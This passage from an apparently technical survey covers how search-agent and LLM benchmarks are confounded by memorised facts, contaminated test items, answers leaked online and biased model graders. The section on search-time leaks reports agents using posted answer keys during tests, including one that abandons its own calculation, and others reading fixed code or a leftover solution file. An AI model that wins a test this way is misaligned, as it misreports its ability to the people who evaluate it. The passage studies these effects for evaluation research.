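An agent that never finds evidence will also probably keep searching until it reaches the limit of 256,000 tokens or 250 steps. It is then prompted to answer from the information it has gathered, which may make it less likely to answer from memory. Such limits matter even in ordinary searches. Chu and colleagues list higher BrowseComp scores when an agent's search history is cleared each time its context fills up: 67.6% rather than 51.4% for DeepSeek V3.2, and 74.9% rather than 60.6% for Kimi K2.5. The blocked experiment did not clear the history this way, and the paper doesn't report how many runs reached the limit.

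Pass@4 could also exaggerate the drop, because it is higher when a model varies its guesses. Suppose a model has narrowed the answer down to four equally likely names. If it picks one at random each time, it has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. If the same misleading document leads it to the same name every time, the chance is 25%. The average accuracy per attempt is 25% in both cases.

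A few extra conditions would help to decide between these explanations:

| Possible cause | Control condition | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Blocked search with explicit permission to guess from memory | Score rises towards the closed-book 26% |
| Misleading documents | An index with only irrelevant documents, or a search tool that finds nothing | Score rises well above 6% |
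| Exhausted budget | Blocked search that ends after five queries | Score rises |
| Less varied guesses | Average accuracy over the four attempts, in both conditions | Gap shrinks |

The closed-book test could also use the search prompt's rules, to check whether the rules alone lower the score. Copying each run before its first search and asking the copy for its best guess would be even more informative. Comparing that guess with the final answer would show how often an agent had the right name and gave it up. If agents still often did this when they were allowed to guess, saw no misleading documents and had plenty of budget left, there would be much stronger evidence that they depend on confirmation.

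### Tracing where queries come from

In the third experiment, the researchers classified each query by where its key information first appeared. They counted the query as model-originated if this was the model's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if it was the search results. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, rising to over 60% in later rounds. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

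A query that starts in the model's reasoning doesn't have to come from memory. An agent may read that the activist was a surgeon, infer that a medical association protested, and search for that. This two-way split also has no category for queries that only repeat details from the question. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces queries to the question, earlier search results, or prior knowledge, which covers anything the first two don't explain. It turns each run into a graph showing which search supported which later query or part of the answer. A program does most of this, and its links matched those in 100 graphs drawn by people with an F1 of 0.86.

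Trying out a guess is also a sensible way to search, as long as the agent checks it. In Sang and colleagues' data, unchecked prior knowledge was most informative about errors when it fed directly into the answer. They combined it with two other signals into a score meant to rank an agent's correct runs above its incorrect ones. On one set of questions, the score correctly ranked 84.0% of pairs made up of one correct and one incorrect run. This fell to 77.7% when they counted prior knowledge anywhere in the run, including in abandoned searches. A raw count of model-originated queries is therefore a poor measure of how much an answer depends on memory. The graphs can't fully measure this either, because they miss any memory that shapes a query without appearing in the log.

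The low rate of evidence use may also have a harmless explanation, since an agent does not need to reuse evidence each time a search returns it. Liu and Zhu found that 20% to 29% of searches returned only evidence that the agent already had, while 6% to 23% returned something new.

### Questions that memory can't answer

Testers can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking about facts the model can't have stored. One way is to rename everyone in a document collection, but this requires an artificial collection. Another is to ask about very recent events, which works on the live web.

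The LiveBrowseComp benchmark has 335 such questions. The researchers collected events from six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and kept only those from the previous 90 days. They then used an obscurity filter to remove well-known events, because models can learn about major news soon after it happens. For example, the filter favoured films with few votes and no box-office revenue. They also dropped facts that might still change, such as league standings.

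Human writers turned the remaining events into questions with several clues. One question describes a film by two production companies, one named after a budgeting method from the 1970s, whose director is also the lead actor. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026. Three people checked each question's evidence and looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones. They discarded the question if they found replacements for every recent page or if any of three other people solved it within 30 minutes.

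Every model scored below 2% closed-book. With search, the 11 models' average scores over four attempts ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%. The paper's abstract gives the drop from BrowseComp as 25 to 40 points, but its results table shows drops ranging from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with an average of 28.6.

### How much of the drop comes from memory

The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of memory because people found the two benchmarks about equally hard. A separate group of searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, in similar times.

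A rough calculation tests whether recall can account for it. Let c be the share of BrowseComp-Plus questions that a model gets right closed-book in at least one of four attempts, and L its LiveBrowseComp score. Assume, generously, that on BrowseComp an agent answers every question in c correctly, and that it does as well on the rest as it does on LiveBrowseComp. Its BrowseComp score would then be

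c + (1 − c) · L

For the six models with published closed-book scores, this gives (in %):

| Model | Closed-book (c) | LiveBrowseComp (L) | BrowseComp, calculated | BrowseComp, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 28.0 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 38.3 | 52.2 | 61.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 31.7 | 49.1 | 62.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 33.9 | 49.3 | 68.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 30.5 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
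| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 28.5 | 43.7 | 59.0 |

Recall could explain the whole drop for MiniMax M2.5. For the other five models, it leaves 9 to 19 points unexplained, even on this generous assumption. Partial memories may explain some of the rest. An agent that can't name Sidhoum may still have learned which newspapers cover Algerian prisons. Similarly, agents in SynthWorlds navigated better among real places than invented ones.

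But the new questions may also be harder for agents in ways that people don't notice. An obscure film from last month may appear on only two or three pages, and the one search service used in the tests may have missed them. Differences in setup could also explain part of the drop. The BrowseComp scores for DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2.5 are identical to those in Chu and colleagues' earlier table. If the researchers took some BrowseComp scores from published reports instead of running the test themselves, those scores may have been obtained with different tools or limits.

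To separate memory from difficulty, researchers could write questions in the same way about equally obscure events from a few years ago, which could have been in the models' training data. If agents did just as badly on those questions, obscurity would be the more likely cause. Giving agents the pages the question writers used would show how many errors come from reading rather than searching.

The paper also reports that model rankings carry over less well to the new questions. The rank correlation is 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, but 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. Much of this drop comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranks last of the 11 models on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without it, the published scores of the other ten give a correlation of about 0.92. The scores better support the conclusion that BrowseComp overstates how well agents find unfamiliar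 facts but still ranks most of them in roughly the right order.

### Automating the questions

Writing and checking such questions by hand is slow. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to produce the 400 English and 400 Chinese questions in *EvoBrowseComp*. One agent searches the web for facts from 2026 and drafts a question whose answer must depend on one of them. A second agent checks whether the new facts are credible and removes older facts that are too well known. A third maps the question's logic as a graph, looks for shortcuts to the answer and sends instructions for the next draft.

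The automation has a price in quality. When people checked 400 of the questions, 87.8% passed all the checks, so about one in eight had some flaw. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had these scores (in %):

| Language | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9.0 | 46.2 |
| Chinese | 14.0 | 38.3 |

Wang and colleagues report that scores without tools are below 11%, but this is true only of the English questions. DeepSeek V3.2 came out in December 2025, before any of the new facts, and still scored 6.3% in English and 10.3% in Chinese without tools. It must have inferred or guessed those answers from older knowledge. It may also have had an advantage because the agents that wrote the questions ran on the same model.

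Each agent could make at most 40 tool calls, so the scores with tools reflect this limit as well as search ability. DeepSeek V4 Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions at its maximum reasoning setting and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% on the English questions, and Steel.dev's leaderboard lists it at 84.3% on the older *BrowseComp* benchmark. The leaderboard score was obtained with different tools and limits, so the 38-point difference doesn't measure how much the model remembers.

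*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a third test with recent facts, in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues asked six models with web search to answer questions about the news. The models had the most trouble finding the relevant reports, which again suggests that reading them is easier.

### When recent facts get old

Recent facts, like invented worlds, stop being useful for evaluation once models train on them. The LiveBrowseComp facts date from early 2026, so a model with training data from that summer may know some of them. Repeating the closed-book test would show which facts the model can recall, but it would not reveal partial knowledge. For example, a model might vaguely remember the film's title, which could still suggest a query.

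Wang and colleagues plan to run this check once a year, remove questions that most leading models can answer without tools, and generate new ones. More frequent updates would be difficult because there are too few suitable new facts and building the first version took about 40,000 GPU hours. Replacing questions also makes scores from different years hard to compare, since a higher score could mean better agents or easier questions. Testing one older model on both versions would help show which, as long as its tools stay the same and its training data predates the facts in both.

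The published results on both new benchmarks cover models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Later models score above 90% on BrowseComp, close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 91.5% for Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 91.2% for Kimi K3. With 1,266 questions, differences this small could easily be chance. Neither source lists BrowseComp scores without tools, so the improvement over earlier models could come from better searching, more knowledge in the weights, or answers posted online. Running the same models without tools, and then with search on questions about events from the past few months, would show how much of this accuracy remains on facts they have never seen.

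## Contaminated test items, leaked answers and biased graders

A search agent's score can rise because someone has posted the test's answers online, even if the agent hasn't become better at searching. In tests without search, the model may have seen the questions in training, the wording of a question may reveal its answer, or the grader may mark correct answers as wrong. Any of these problems can lead researchers to attribute points to the wrong source when they compare prompts.

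### Memorised questions and known facts

*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Suppose a closed-book test includes the question "How long did Sidhoum's hunger strike last?" A model could answer correctly because it learned the fact from news reports, which is the kind of knowledge the tester wants to measure. But if it memorised the question and answer from a copy of the test, it may have learned nothing else about Sidhoum, so its correct answer is no evidence that it has learned similar facts.

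Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, define contamination relative to what a test is supposed to measure. The same news report is then legitimate training material for a test of knowledge but a leak for a test of reading, because the model can answer without reading the supplied text. They distinguish five kinds of leak, which in Sidhoum's case could look like this:

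| What the model has seen | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test item | The question about the strike's length, in any wording | Keep the test secret |
| The source of the item | The news report behind the question | Write questions that combine several sources |
| A later outcome | News that the strike is over, when the test asks for a prediction | Ask about events still unresolved when training ended |
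| The pattern of the items | Thousands of similar questions about other activists | Change names and numbers, or generate new items |
| The answer, during the test | A web page listing the test's answers | Block access and read the agent's logs |

Keeping a test secret prevents only the first kind. It is also hard to judge from published reports which leaks a tester has ruled out. Two outside coders who checked 29 documents for this and related information agreed only weakly, with a median kappa of 0.21.

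### Searching for test items in training data

If a text collection is public, testers can search it for test items. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, split each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and calculated

η = strings found in the collection / all strings

They call an item *dirty* if η is at least 80%. For reading tests they searched for the passage, and for most other tests they searched for the question. These are some of their results (dirty items in %):

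| Benchmark | The Pile (text up to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | Web crawl, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |

SQuAD has the highest contamination rate in DCLM-baseline among the 24 benchmarks, at 40.1%, but this is a share of its passages, which come from Wikipedia. It suggests that models have been trained on SQuAD's sources, which is weaker than evidence that they have memorised its questions. For MMLU, the search found the questions themselves. Across all benchmarks, 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format.

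A test item copied onto the web may not end up in a model's training data, because developers filter that data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a filter that looks for matching 8-grams (sequences of eight words or tokens) and gives rare ones more weight. It flagged at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the training data. Even this small share could matter, because a single document can contain a whole test. The filter also misses paraphrased or translated items.

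A contamination rate also doesn't show how much a score has risen. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, flagged 13.8% of them as contaminated, and estimated that contamination adds about 5.4 points to accuracy in science and technical subjects. The paper calculated this gain by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, so the estimate depends on an assumption about how much each leaked question helps.

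### Reworded copies

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for *semantic duplicates*, which are training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They searched the public training data of the Olmo 3 model and found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming tasks, and for about 76% of the problems in another set, CodeForces. They then applied the filters that several leading developers have described, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

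To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, exact and reworded copies both raised accuracy by about 20 points. The half that the model hadn't seen gained as much as the other, so a common check for contamination, comparing a model's score on items found in its training data with its score on the rest, would have missed it.

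Training on similar texts that weren't duplicates barely changed the MuSR score, and the gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks. The model seems to have learned to solve this type of problem rather than to reason better in general. For MuSR, the evidence that general reasoning didn't improve is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark and may have been unable to show any improvement there.

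Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 real training examples are semantic duplicates. Mixing in artificial duplicates at this rate raised accuracy on unseen MuSR items by 10 to 11 points, so a rate of a few hundredths of a percent, like the one in *K2-Horizon*, isn't necessarily harmless. This doesn't mean that contamination has raised Olmo 3's published score by that much, because they found no duplicates of MuSR items in the data they searched.

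### When the training data is secret

When developers keep their training data secret, outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a method that uses the order of the questions in a test's published file. The tester compares the probability the model assigns to the questions in that order with the probability it assigns to shuffled versions. If the published order is consistently more probable, that is strong evidence that the model was trained on the file. The method can't detect questions that appeared in the training data one at a time or paraphrased.

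Other detectors can be almost useless, and a clean result from a weak one is little evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test items. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tried several detectors on a model deliberately trained on test items. It measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a contaminated item above a clean one, which is 50% for random guessing. Three of the detectors averaged 51% to 56%, and 47% to 55% after the model had further reinforcement learning. A method that uses a second model for comparison still averaged 88% after a shorter round of this training.

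Testers can also write new questions. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) generates questions about facts from before and after a model's training cutoff. A lower score on the newer facts is ambiguous, though, because the model has lost both the memorised questions and the facts it learned legitimately. LiveBrowseComp's closed-book scores of under 2% have the same ambiguity. New questions about old facts can separate the two, as in this invented example:

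| Test set | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Published questions about old facts | 70 |
| New questions about old facts | 62 |
| New questions about new facts | 30 |

If the three sets are equally difficult, having seen the questions adds 8 points and knowing the facts adds 32. An easier version of the test rewords the published questions, which is a common check according to *Test of Time* (2025). But the MuSR results suggest that contamination can also improve answers to reworded or even new questions of the same type, so both versions may underestimate its effect.

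### How MuSiQue has aged

MuSiQue is a benchmark of multi-hop questions, based on Wikipedia, that developers built to require documents. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, the paper that introduced the retriever HippoRAG 2, tested Llama-3.3-70B on MuSiQue and other benchmarks with and without documents. The F1 scores for word overlap were:

| Benchmark | No documents | With HippoRAG 2 | Gain |
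|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54.9 | 63.3 | 8.4 |
| HotpotQA | 47.3 | 75.5 | 28.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 42.8 | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| MuSiQue | 26.1 | 48.6 | 22.5 |
| LV-Eval (altered questions) | 6.0 | 12.9 | 6.9 |

The model gets more than half of its MuSiQue score without any documents. A tester who reported only the score of 48.6 could mistake remembered answers for good retrieval and reading. This can happen even when the documents lack the answer, as Joren and colleagues' results with insufficient context show.

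The 26.1 doesn't show whether Llama memorised MuSiQue's questions or learned the underlying facts from Wikipedia. Either way, the questions it can answer without documents don't test its reading. The questions stay fixed while each generation of models trains on more text, so the share that models can answer without documents will probably keep growing. Running older models on the same questions would show how fast that share has grown.

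LV-Eval replaces key words and phrases to keep models from answering from memory, and Llama's closed-book score on it is 6.0. But Llama's score with retrieval is also very low, so the questions must be harder for other reasons too. The 20-point difference between its closed-book scores on MuSiQue and LV-Eval therefore doesn't measure how much memory contributes.

### Answers found during the test

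Search agents can find a benchmark's answers online even if their training data didn't include the benchmark. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a page that appeared to be a copy of HLE on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case, an agent abandoned its own calculation and used the posted answer.

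Questions that lead agents to such pages might be easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the same questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the leak added about half a point to the overall HLE score, which would matter only between closely ranked models. However, other sites also host copies. Limiting the search to pages from before a benchmark's release also lowered HLE scores, but this removes legitimate new pages as well.

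HLE's developers require users to request access to the official copy. They also included a *canary string*, a unique marker that lets model developers filter the test out of training data. Neither measure prevented the leaks, because other people had uploaded open copies, some with the marker removed.

Han and colleagues identified leaks by web address, which doesn't show whether the page contains the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked the content of the pages for six medical benchmarks. When an agent's search results included links that looked related to a benchmark, its accuracy was higher on four benchmarks and lower on two. When a page contained both the question and the answer, accuracy was usually very high. On MedMCQA, the agent Tongyi Deep Research opened such pages for 507 of 2,089 questions and got about 95% of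 them right. Leaving these questions out lowers its score from about 87% to 85%.

The paper reports that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from a subset of 149 HLE questions, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions without suspicious links. But the agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, so explicit answers can account for at most 2 points of the gap. The rest may reflect a difference in difficulty.

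Leaks can also be frequent without raising scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that a search for leaks flagged 11 correct BrowseComp answers from its multi-agent system. After Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those questions, eight answers were still correct, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Rerunning flagged questions is therefore fairer than marking them all wrong, though it can't correct for leaks that the search missed.

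Agents can find leaked answers without a search engine. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, reviewed agents' logs and found that a model fixing old software bugs had sometimes read a later version of the same code, with the bug already fixed. CAISI also found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a test's configuration file. A fixed document collection such as BrowseComp-Plus keeps the open web out, but agents can still find leaked answers if someone has left them in the collection.

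All these leaks make tools look more useful than they are. They also mislead readers about where the gain comes from, because a leaked answer key counts as a retrieved document.

### Clues in the item itself

Some questions give away their answers even when nothing has leaked. Suppose the people who wrote the contradictory sentences in e-SNLI often used the word "nobody". A model could then label many pairs correctly without reading the first sentence, and a tester would credit it with understanding the definitions.

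*Partial-input tests* check for this by removing something that a reader should need:

| Hidden part | What a score above chance suggests |
|---|---|
| The passage | Memory, or clues in the question |
| The question, with the answer options left visible | Patterns in the options, or memorised items |
| The first sentence of a pair | Clues in the wording of the second |

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues' closed-book column is a test of the first kind. If the correct option is usually the longest and most carefully worded, a test that hides the question would reveal this. The relevant baseline is random guessing or always choosing the most common answer, whichever is more accurate.

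A high partial-input score shows that a shortcut exists, but a model given the whole item may still use all of it. Shortcuts that depend on two parts together, such as an option that repeats a rare word from the question, can exist even when the score is low. To check whether a model relies on a clue, a tester can keep the clue and change the correct answer, for example by writing sentences with "nobody" that do follow from the first sentence.

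It can be hard to tell whether a model has memorised a test item or is guessing from clues in it. In *Testset Slot Guessing*, the tester hides one answer option and asks the model to reproduce it, on the theory that only a model that has seen the item can do so. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran this test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on both newly generated questions and existing benchmarks. The models sometimes guessed a hidden option even in the new questions, which the paper attributes to patterns in the options. Testers therefore need to compare success on an old benchmark with success on new items of the same format before inferring contamination.

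### Graders that overrule the answer key

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, January 2026) tested how 13 language models grade answers against a reference that contradicts their parametric knowledge.

For each question, they replaced the reference with another answer of the same type. A random swap took it from elsewhere in the dataset, so the answer to a question about a goalkeeper might be someone who never played football. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. They kept only replacements that all 13 graders considered wrong. They then prepared two full-sentence responses, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement, and had each grader mark both against each reference. Whichever reference it has, a grader that follows instructions accepts the matching response and rejects the other. Accuracy in percent was:

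| Grader | SciQ, original reference | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 78.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 72.6 | 86.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 77.1 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.1 | 99.3 |

A grader that rejected every response would score 50%. The largest losses came from rejecting responses that matched the swapped reference, but Llama-3.3-70B scored below 50%, so it must also have accepted the original answer when given the swapped reference in at least 28% of cases. Most graders did worse on SciQ's science questions than on PopQA's obscure facts, probably because their stored knowledge of basic science is firmer.

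In another condition, Lee and colleagues took questions where the grader's own answer differed from the original reference and used the grader's answer as the new reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the errors came from the conflict between the grader's answer and the reference, rather than from the format or the instructions.

Prompting helped only partly. With random swaps on SciQ, a stricter instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Lee and colleagues conclude that even strong graders are unreliable under conflict, though their results for models trained to reason are more encouraging. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

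This weakness matters most in tests with altered documents, where the expected answer is false by design, and rarely matters on ordinary benchmarks with correct references. In the earlier example, a model gives 60 altered and 20 original answers, so its true memorization ratio is 25%. If the grader rejects 30% of the altered answers even though they match the answer key, only 42 count, and the ratio rises to 20/62, or 32%. The model then seems to ignore documents more often than it does.

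Fully renamed worlds are probably safer because their questions are about invented people, so the grader has no competing answer. Lee and colleagues also found smaller drops when the swapped reference named an obscure person instead of a famous one. But a test that keeps real names and changes only numbers or dates, like one of Tighidet and colleagues' tests, would be vulnerable if a model like GPT-4o graded it.

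For names, dates and numbers, a program can often compare the answer with a list of accepted forms. This prevents a model grader's stored knowledge from affecting the mark, but the program may reject correct answers with unusual wording. If a test needs a model as grader, the tester can first run Lee and colleagues' procedure on a sample of its questions, using responses whose correct marks are known. Showing the grader the two answers without the question might also help, since the grader would then be less likely to use its stored knowledge.
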